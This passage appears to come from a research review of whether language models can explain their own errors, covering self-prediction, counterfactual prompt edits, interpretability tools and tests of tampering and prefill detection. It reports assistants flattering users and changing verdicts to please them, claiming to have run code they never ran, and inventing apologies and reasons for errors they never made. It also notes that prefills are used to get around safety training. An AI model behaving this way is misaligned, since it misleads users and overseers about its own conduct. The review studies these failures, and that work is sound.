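Privileged access matters when the user decides which model to ask. If another model explains the error equally well from the same transcript, the user has no special reason to ask the one that made it, and might prefer a model that is cheaper or has no earlier answer to defend. If the original model can add something that isn't in the transcript, its account is worth having even if it is only sometimes right, provided someone has measured how often.

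Users can mostly ignore the debate about second-order representations, because it matters more for understanding what models are than for correcting their errors. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. They would not call this introspection, and they are probably right, but an engineer would still find the alarm useful if it were reliable.

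None of the four definitions guarantees that the reported state caused the error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a related point about an Anthropic method that translates hidden states into English. One copy of the model describes a state in words, and another reconstructs the state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description contained enough information to identify the state, but it may still be wrong about what the state does. In the same way, an agent could report truthfully that it was representing a server as a test server when it deleted the data, even if it would have deleted the data anyway.

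Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a direct sign that a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden preferences about features like noise and price, which the model had to learn from examples of choices. The researchers then asked the model how much weight each feature had, in a separate conversation where it had no record of its choices to read.

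Early in training, the model already chose well, but its reports of its preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. They measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 0 means no similarity and 1 means identical.

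This method is promising because it tests grounding without relying on what the model says. But the models were reporting stable preferences learned from many examples, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder once may have no such preference to report. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

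## Does a model know more about its behaviour than another reader of the same transcript?

Comparing a model with an outside reader takes a second model and a way to mark both models' answers, but no access to the first model's weights. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2024, and their results appear to conflict, with some finding that a model has a clear advantage on questions about itself and others finding none. Many of the tests use questions about what a model would do, because the answers are easier to mark than explanations of why it did something.

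### Predicting one's own answers

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. For example, if the first model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", they trained it to predict the second character of its answer, "u", without first writing the answer or any reasoning. Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money.

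The researchers then tested both models on kinds of prompt that were not in their training. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of training examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples.

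In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour (35.4 percent) more often than its old behaviour (21.7 percent).

The researchers speculate that a model does this by simulating itself, working out "Fuji" in some of its layers and picking out the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

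Binder and colleagues got a different result in the part of their study closest to explaining an error, where they trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Llama could predict its own next word, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting what would change its answer.

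### Resemblance instead of introspection

A model may predict itself well only because the predictor and its target are alike. Two friends with the same taste in food can each guess what the other will order by picking what they would like themselves, without any access to the other's mind. A model could predict its own behaviour in the same way, and it would then predict a closely related model nearly as well. Binder's experiment could not rule this out because Llama and GPT-4o are not closely related.

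Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models that were much more alike. They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" (an invented example). For each pair, they calculated how much more probable the model found the first sentence:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

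They also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If a model can introspect on its grammar, its stated preference should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model. Some of the 21 openly available models in the study differed only in the random numbers that their training started from.

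One model's stated preferences matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but the match didn't improve further when they were the same model. All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance however the researchers measured it, so confusion about the question can't explain the lack of improvement. An experiment on predicting words also found no privileged access.

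This shows that comparison with a model from a different family is a weak test of self-knowledge. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and also found that untrained models did this poorly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets the two studies together as showing that models predict themselves better than others can because each has access to the abstractions it has learned. This advantage doesn't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

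An advantage from resemblance would still be a practical reason to ask the same model about an error, though a fresh copy would do equally well.

The same objection applies to *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which used a set of tests called Introspect-Bench on models without any special training. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but the comparison did not control for similarity. One of the four tasks is about past behaviour. The model reads a text it wrote and has to pick, from several paraphrases, the prompt that produced it. Grok 4.1 Fast chose correctly 61 percent of the time, and every other model scored below 50 percent. Models did not have to explain a mistake in any of the tasks.

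### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Explanations are harder to score than predictions because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model does in similar cases. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

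In their experiment, a model answers a question with two possible answers and explains its choice. The questions come from seven datasets and ask, for example, whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon resign, or whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar question, usually one that differs in only one or two details, and guesses how the first model will answer it. It makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. The measure is called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

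NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, it has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30 percent. A negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. They helped most on the diabetes questions (an average NSG of 42.8 percent) and least on the moral dilemmas (6.0 percent).

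But any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 percent | 31.2 percent | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 percent | 33.2 percent | 1.7 |
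| GPT-5 | 35.9 percent | 31.7 percent | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 percent | 28.0 percent | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 percent | 30.2 percent | 2.7 |

A model's explanation of its own behaviour has a consistent but small advantage over another model's explanation. The other model's explanation gave the predictor between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit of the model's own. Some of the difference may come from reasoning traces, which a model could consult when explaining itself. The Gemma models don't write such traces, and they had the smallest advantage, though it was still above zero.

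Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as privileged self-knowledge, but their outside model explained its own answer, which happened to be the same, and never tried to explain the first model's. Suppose two models both diagnose heart disease, one because of the patient's age and the other because of the type of chest pain. Even if each described its own reasons perfectly, the second model's explanation would be a poor guide to the first model. The swap therefore shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but not that a careful outsider would have done worse if asked why the first model answered as it did.

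The study's results also combine right and wrong answers, and its moral dilemmas have no right answer, so the findings are not specific to errors. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some explanations were not post hoc.

Although the average was positive, some explanations were badly wrong. For the models whose rates the paper lists, between 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Any reader might have proposed that principle as the reason for the first choice, but the model did not follow it.

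Models can also explain a decision by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it. These counterfactual explanations are more useful than a general principle because an engineer can make the change and check whether the decision reverses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) calls models' counterfactual explanations of their own decisions unreliable.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

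The largest test of this kind uses mistakes and oddities that arose without anyone planting them. *Would this change your answer?*, which came out of Anthropic's fellows programme in August 2026, describes an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The software runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
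2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. It runs between 5 and 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

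In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two numbers, "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.

Gemma generally traced each step of the arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that contradicted those steps. Anyone rereading the response could find the contradiction, but its cause is less obvious. A reader might attribute the contradiction to the surrounding code, a reluctance to point out a bug, or the names "max" and "min", which are misleading because the first number isn't the maximum.

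The edits showed that the names were the main cause of the error. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, compared with 57 percent of responses with "upper" and "lower". Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. Asking Gemma to look for bugs reduced the error rate only to 43 percent, and adding a code comment that explained what the two numbers did reduced it only to 73 percent.

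Some causes are harder to guess. The researchers also ran the procedure on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. One user asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14, and the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning trace included the claim that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly overlooked the effect of position when they explained their choice of stockings.

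### Reading the hidden states from outside

The researchers used these experiments to test tools that read a model's hidden states. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. The false claims were hard to spot because they came from ideas that the investigating agent had considered worth testing.

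One predictor had only the transcript. Others could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes a hidden state in English.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks a hidden state down into features, each with a short label.

The researchers scored predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For Gemma's behaviour, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone. With each of the three tools it scored 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812, so none of them helped. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them.

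The tools' output changed the predictors' answers on 8 to 16 percent of claims. Sometimes this helped, and sometimes the output was misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had supplied one from memory and that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor without tools noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and correctly predicted that changing the default would have an effect.

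The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other. A search of the autoencoder's descriptions found an explicit statement of the cause for 3 of 479 true claims.

The researchers note several limits to this result. The predictors could read hidden states but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. All three tools read activations, and a method that studied the model's weights might do better. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without a test. The behaviours were also fairly simple. In a summary of *Would this change your answer?* on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the researchers say that Anthropic mostly uses such tools on harder questions that no rerun can settle directly, such as whether a model knew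 it was concealing misbehaviour. They still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive until tested.

The result is also weak evidence of what a model can do with its own hidden states, because a tool that translates a state into a few English sentences loses much of what the state contains, while the model can use the state directly. Researchers have to question the model to find out whether it does.

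### What training adds

Untrained models' explanations of their own odd behaviour were of little use. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models judging the same kind of claim about edits. The explanations didn't improve the judgements of any of the five. This result is probably more relevant to explaining errors than the positive result from Mayne and colleagues, because it concerns mistakes and oddities in open-ended replies.

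The researchers then trained both models on the outcomes of the experiments. Each model saw its own response and a proposed edit, and learned to answer whether the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers tested whether this carried over to a new setting, using posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, to which the user had added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82 percent of the cases where this was true and 9 percent of those where it was false. Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, said so in 67 and 12 percent of these cases respectively. The larger Qwen never said so before training, and afterwards said so in 11 percent of the true cases.

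On new examples of odd behaviour, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus, a strong outside reader. Matching Opus is an achievement for a model as small as Qwen3-8B, but it isn't evidence that the model used information an outside reader lacks.

The researchers repeated Binder's comparison to look for inside knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models in tests with planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that such effects may be fragile, or that a wider range of behaviour may require more training before any private information becomes useful.

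Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The trained explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. The model has learned to write explanations that look like experimental results, but it has run no experiment on the case in question.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found better evidence that a trained explanation can depend on the model's own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without some cue, such as a hint. They took the correct responses from tests of the model before training. But training alters a model's behaviour slightly, so some of these responses no longer matched what the model did. In those cases, the model could follow its training examples or describe its current behaviour. It described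 its current behaviour 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgements, and 63 percent on whether it would refuse a request.

This happened only when the training also penalised large changes in behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. With it, the effect held even when the researchers replaced the training examples with ones that described Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53 percent of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 percent, but they still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's.

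The researchers copied hidden states from one prompt into another at many points. Where this shifted the model's answer, it tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The same internal states therefore seem to contribute to both the answer and the explanation. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this kind of grounding in models that reported their preferences.

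Guo and colleagues claim only that the explanations match behaviour, not that the model is aware of its computations. Each model was trained on one kind of cue and one form of question, and the question already named the possible cause. Someone who asks about a real error usually wants the model to find the cause.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports the largest advantage so far for a model over another reader. The researchers added a new role to Qwen3.6-27B, an "observer" that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the hidden states behind the assistant's replies. In training, the researchers rewarded it only for accuracy about the assistant's behaviour.

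The tests asked, for example, whether the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user, proposed cheating on a coding task, or claimed to have run code that it never ran. The average AUROC scores were:

| Who answered, without writing out reasoning | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| A more capable outside model that read the transcript | 0.828 |
| The assistant itself, when asked directly | 0.776 |
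| Inkling-Small, a larger model trained on the observer's examples | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, another larger model trained on them | 0.647 |

The paper attributes the observer's lead over the last two models to privileged access. But both scored well below an outside model that had received no such training, so they were poor representatives of what an outsider can do. The lead shrinks from 0.22 to 0.08 when the observer is compared with the best outsider, and some of the remaining gap might exist because that outsider had not practised on the assistant's behaviour. When the observer and an outside model, GLM-5.3, both reasoned in writing before answering, they scored 0.823 and 0.822.

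The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has simply learned to model the assistant. The training also raised the assistant's own score from 0.776 to 0.892 when the researchers asked it the questions directly, a side effect that may matter more to users.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | What the model had to do | Outsider | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main test | Predict a feature of its own short answer | A model from another family, trained on the same examples | 13 to 17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
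| Binder and colleagues, hints and follow-ups | Predict whether pressure would change its answer | The same | None |
| Song and colleagues, grammar | State a preference that matches its own probabilities | Near-twins, untrained | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain an answer with two options | A model from another family, explaining its own matching answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| CHIVE | Predict whether an edit would change odd behaviour | A model from another family, trained on the same examples | None |
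| Introspective oversight | Detect misbehaviour in a finished reply | A more capable model, untrained | 0.08 AUROC, or none with written reasoning |

These results are compatible because the tasks require different information. A model predicting its next word can start the computation that would produce the word and report part of the result, so the information it needs is in its hidden states or soon will be. The claim that Gemma misread randomNum because of the names "max" and "min" depends on what would have happened with other names, in a run that never took place. Gemma's hidden states for the original prompt may contain evidence that it associated those names with a range, but they contain no record of how it would have responded to "a" and "b". It has to estimate that, as an outsider does. This would explain why the advantage disappeared in Binder's test with hints and in CHIVE, though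 not why Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage in a test with hints.

The result also depends on the choice of outsider. A model can more easily outperform a very different model that hasn't been trained on its behaviour than one that is nearly identical to it. An outsider that has seen thousands of examples can learn the model's habits, so any advantage the model still has must come from something those examples don't reveal. But similarity can't fully explain why an outsider does as well as the model itself, because Qwen and Llama come from different companies and still predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own in the CHIVE experiment.

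Finally, much of what these studies measure is knowledge of tendencies, such as how readily a model gives in to a user's opinion. A tendency shows up in many responses, and a model can learn to report it. But a single mistake may be caused by a detail of one prompt. A model that knows it is easily swayed might blame the user's opinion for every wrong verdict. Opus, as an outsider, made this error when asked to explain the Qwen models' verdicts. It blamed the user's opinion every time, even when removing that opinion made no difference.

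On present evidence, someone who wants to know why Gemma got randomNum wrong has little reason to prefer Gemma's explanation to one from a stronger model with the same transcript. Either model could suggest the names as a possible cause. If the error recurs when the prompt is run again, testing that suggestion is cheap, because a full CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars in Opus fees, plus the cost of running the model under study.

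## Can a model tell its own slip from words put in its mouth?

Gemma did write the wrong range for randomNum, so something in its computation produced the error. Researchers can also ask a model to explain an error it never made. None of the model's computation produced that error, so its explanation can come only from the text in front of it and what it learned in training. If the model explains such errors as readily and in as much detail as its own, a fluent explanation is no evidence that it used anything but the text. Even a model that can tell the two kinds of error apart may be doing so by reading carefully.

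### Apologies for events that never happened

The simplest version of this test needs only a chatbot. In the AI Weirdness post *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, the blogger opened a new conversation with ChatGPT and complained that the month before, it had supposedly advised a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. According to the complaint, the giraffe now spent its days stripping leaves from the trees on campus, and the board wanted an explanation and a formal apology.

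ChatGPT supplied both. It wrote that it had relied too heavily on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence" and not enough on executive competency, although it had never given that advice. It also apologised for recommending the sale of a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, and claimed that robotic ducks were already leading the dinosaurs away.

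In these cases ChatGPT may have been playing along with an obvious joke, so a more ordinary complaint is better evidence. The author claimed that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT replied with an explanation that a gardener would probably have believed, saying it had given her generic timing better suited to crops that frost can kill, such as tomatoes.

The examples in AI Weirdness support the conclusion that a chatbot's apology is not evidence that the error happened. They don't support its broader conclusion that all apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are meaningless improvisation. ChatGPT apologized for bad advice after the user said it had given some, though the conversation contained none. If the advice had been there, ChatGPT could have reread it and perhaps identified what was wrong, but its explanation of why it gave the advice might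 have sounded the same.

### A forced word and a planted intention

A prefill, which is text that someone else inserts into the model's side of the conversation, makes the test harder because the false evidence is now in the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that combines a prefill with concept injection:

1. The prompt shows Claude a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks which word comes to mind.
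2. The researcher fills in the answer with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
4. The researcher repeats the test with the concept vector for "bread" added to the hidden states of the sentence, just before the forced answer.

Without the injection, Claude typically says that the word was an accident. This is correct, but any reader could see that "bread" has nothing to do with a clock. Claude could have reread the sentence and worked out that it would have answered differently, or it could have consulted its earlier hidden states, which contain a prediction of the coming answer. If it consults those states, planting "bread" in them should lead it to say that it meant the word.

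The planted concept did fool Claude Opus 4.1 in some cases. It more often said that it had meant to write the word. Lindsey measured this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word:

apology rate = (answers that call the word an accident) / (all answers)

Another Claude model sorted the answers. An answer did not count as an apology if Opus 4.1 first said it had meant the word and then backtracked.

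| What the researcher injected | Where | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | It usually called the word an accident |
| The concept of the forced word | The sentence, before the word | It apologised less often |
| The concept of some other random word | The sentence, before the word | It apologised more often than with the matching concept |
| The concept of the forced word | The question that followed the word | No similar drop in apologies |

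The third condition shows that a disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Singh and colleagues object to other injection experiments because a model may notice only that something is unusual. That objection is weaker here, since a vague sense of something unusual would not make Claude accept "bread" in particular. The last condition shows that timing matters too. If the injection only made Claude more favourable to the word "bread", it should also have worked when applied during the question.

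Lindsey also found that Claude could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not overwritten what it read. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when the injection was slightly past the middle layer. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had no useful effect here, which suggests the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. Apologies fell most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and by less in many other Claude models.

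The experiment is good evidence that a model's claim about its intention can depend on its earlier hidden states. But the claim was false in these trials, because the researcher had chosen the word. Claude also gave reasons for thinking of the word, which it must have invented. It stood by a plausible reason in one example, but in the "bread" example the reason was so strange that Claude retreated from it. In a sentence such as "I meant to write that because the clock reminded me of a bakery" (an invented example), the first half could therefore come from an earlier hidden state and the second half from the text alone.

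The mechanism may be simple. Lindsey suggests that some parts of the model compare each word with what the model had predicted at that point. This would help with ordinary text prediction and with spotting prefills, which people use to get around a model's safety training. The comparison needs no information about why the model predicted a word. It may not even involve anything like a remembered plan, since the injection could have made "bread" seem to fit the sentence better.

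If the same check works for real slips, it could still help users tell whether an error was an accident of the software's random draw. When the draw picks an unlikely word, the model's earlier states favoured a different one, so the model might correctly call the word an accident. If an agent runs a delete command that it had given a high probability, the check should show that the command was not an accident of the draw. The user would still not know what made the command likely. The experiment also tested only single words, one message before the question and with one prompt wording, so it is unclear whether the check would work for a command from an hour ago.

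### Tampering that nobody mentions

Lindsey asked Claude directly whether the word was an accident. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested whether models comment on tampering without being asked. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each of 19 openly available models answered 100 simple factual questions, with 101 different replacements for each question.

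Three of the tested models also judged all the replies, by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 percent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 percent of their replies, again depending on the model. They stated that something had replaced a word in fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies.

When models did comment on the odd word, they typically gave an innocent explanation. After the software put "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B said a misplaced "scarf" was an attempt to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B treated "doormat" as a mistake in the user's question. The user might easily have believed the first two explanations, since the odd words appeared in the models' own replies.

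Cetoli also measured how unexpected the models found the text that followed each swap, using a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal of a token = −ln(probability the model gave that token)

A token with a probability of 50 percent has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with 1 percent has 4.6. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in a normal answer. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally but that almost none can report what happened.

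Higher surprisal is weak evidence that a model has recognized that its text was altered, because strange text is harder to continue whoever wrote it. gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase in surprisal but mentioned the odd word in only 13 percent of replies. The test also made correct reports unusually difficult, because the software kept swapping words throughout the reply. If a model tried to write that "lantern" had replaced "the", the software changed that "the" too. One model's attempt came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". This may help explain why correct reports were so rare, but it doesn't explain the made-up typos and jokes.

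Warning models about tampering helps them detect it only a little. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open models that someone might have altered their reasoning traces, and then altered half of them. The models' accuracy was mostly only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and often not clearly above it, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's. In early tests without the warning, the models performed at chance.

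Napa and colleagues then repeated the test with traces from other models. No model was significantly better at spotting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's. The models did well only at finding irrelevant extra steps. When told that a trace contained one, they found it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases on one set of questions. They located reworded or missing steps in only a few percent. A missing step is harder for any reader to notice than an irrelevant one.

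If software has altered a model's reasoning trace, the model might cite the altered version as its own reasoning when asked about an error. The study covered only open models because the companies behind the strongest closed models do not let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

### Recognising one's own writing

Some models can recognise inserted text when asked about it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own, and told it to answer only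 "me" or "not me".

When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned it in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never disowned text that it had really written. The researchers combine the two results in one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of inserted texts disowned + share of genuine texts accepted) / 2

At its best, Opus 4.5 scores about 67.5 percent, the average of 35 and 100, where guessing would score 50. Four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion. False alarms were rare for most models, but Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of its own reasoning as inserted.

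These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning. Warning models before they continued the text also made them detect more insertions, but it increased false alarms too. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often the model mistook its own text for an insertion under the same prompt.

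Claude models seem to rely largely on style to recognize inserted text. When another model rewrote the text but kept its arguments, the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown it rose almost fivefold, and the odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose more than twentyfold. Rewriting made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to whether the text contradicted its preference. The tested model had written the original inserted text itself, in response to a separate request, so the low detection rates are less surprising. The unfamiliar opinions were in the model's own style.

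Recognizing text by its style is a kind of reading. A literary scholar can spot a forged letter without access to the supposed author's thoughts, and an outside model that knew Claude's style could presumably spot text that Claude didn't write. A model that correctly answers "not me" may therefore have no information about what happened when the text first appeared.

Sometimes the clue was stray formatting rather than the writing itself. In tests on longer sessions, the researchers' software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned such messages. Performance also varied with the type of session. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding sessions but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite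 pattern.

To remove such accidental clues, Wang and colleagues took fixed conversations and replaced single assistant messages with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling the originals from the replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced message. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did, so a user who doesn't ask about authorship probably won't be told that a message was replaced.

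### Claiming successes and disowning failures

The coding sessions came from SWE-bench, a test in which agents try to fix real bugs in software projects. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias and suggest that the models were partly assigning credit or responsibility, not only recognizing their own work. Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful sessions.

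The success bias may come from a reasonable inference rather than anything like vanity. If a capable model usually fixes such bugs, a failed session is somewhat more likely to be a weaker model's work, and an outside reader could reasonably use the same clue. But users mostly ask for explanations of failures, and in those cases the clue would lead a model to attribute its own work to another model.

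ChatGPT did the reverse when it accepted blame for hiring the giraffe. Both the models and the questions were different. Wang and colleagues asked neutrally who had written the text, while the user who complained about the giraffe stated as fact that ChatGPT had given the advice. People who ask a chatbot why it made a mistake usually assume it made one, so they are probably more likely to get an undeserved apology than a denial.

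Telling a model who wrote an answer can also change how firmly it defends that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick irrationally to an earlier answer it saw as its own. This tendency shrank dramatically when the researchers told it that the answer came from a different model of similar size. A model asked about a mistake might therefore defend words just because the conversation attributes them to it, even if another model or the developer wrote them.

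### Choice blindness

People also explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

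The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Even including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

The researchers also compared the reasons participants gave for real and swapped choices. Independent raters, who did not know which were which, found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some reasons for swapped choices could only have come from the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, as when someone praised a smile but the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn. So people can make up a reason from the evidence in front of them, but their real choice sometimes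 still influences what they say.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the same idea to judgements of chatbot replies. Fifty people read pairs of replies and chose the better one from each pair. Wu sometimes showed them the rejected reply as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

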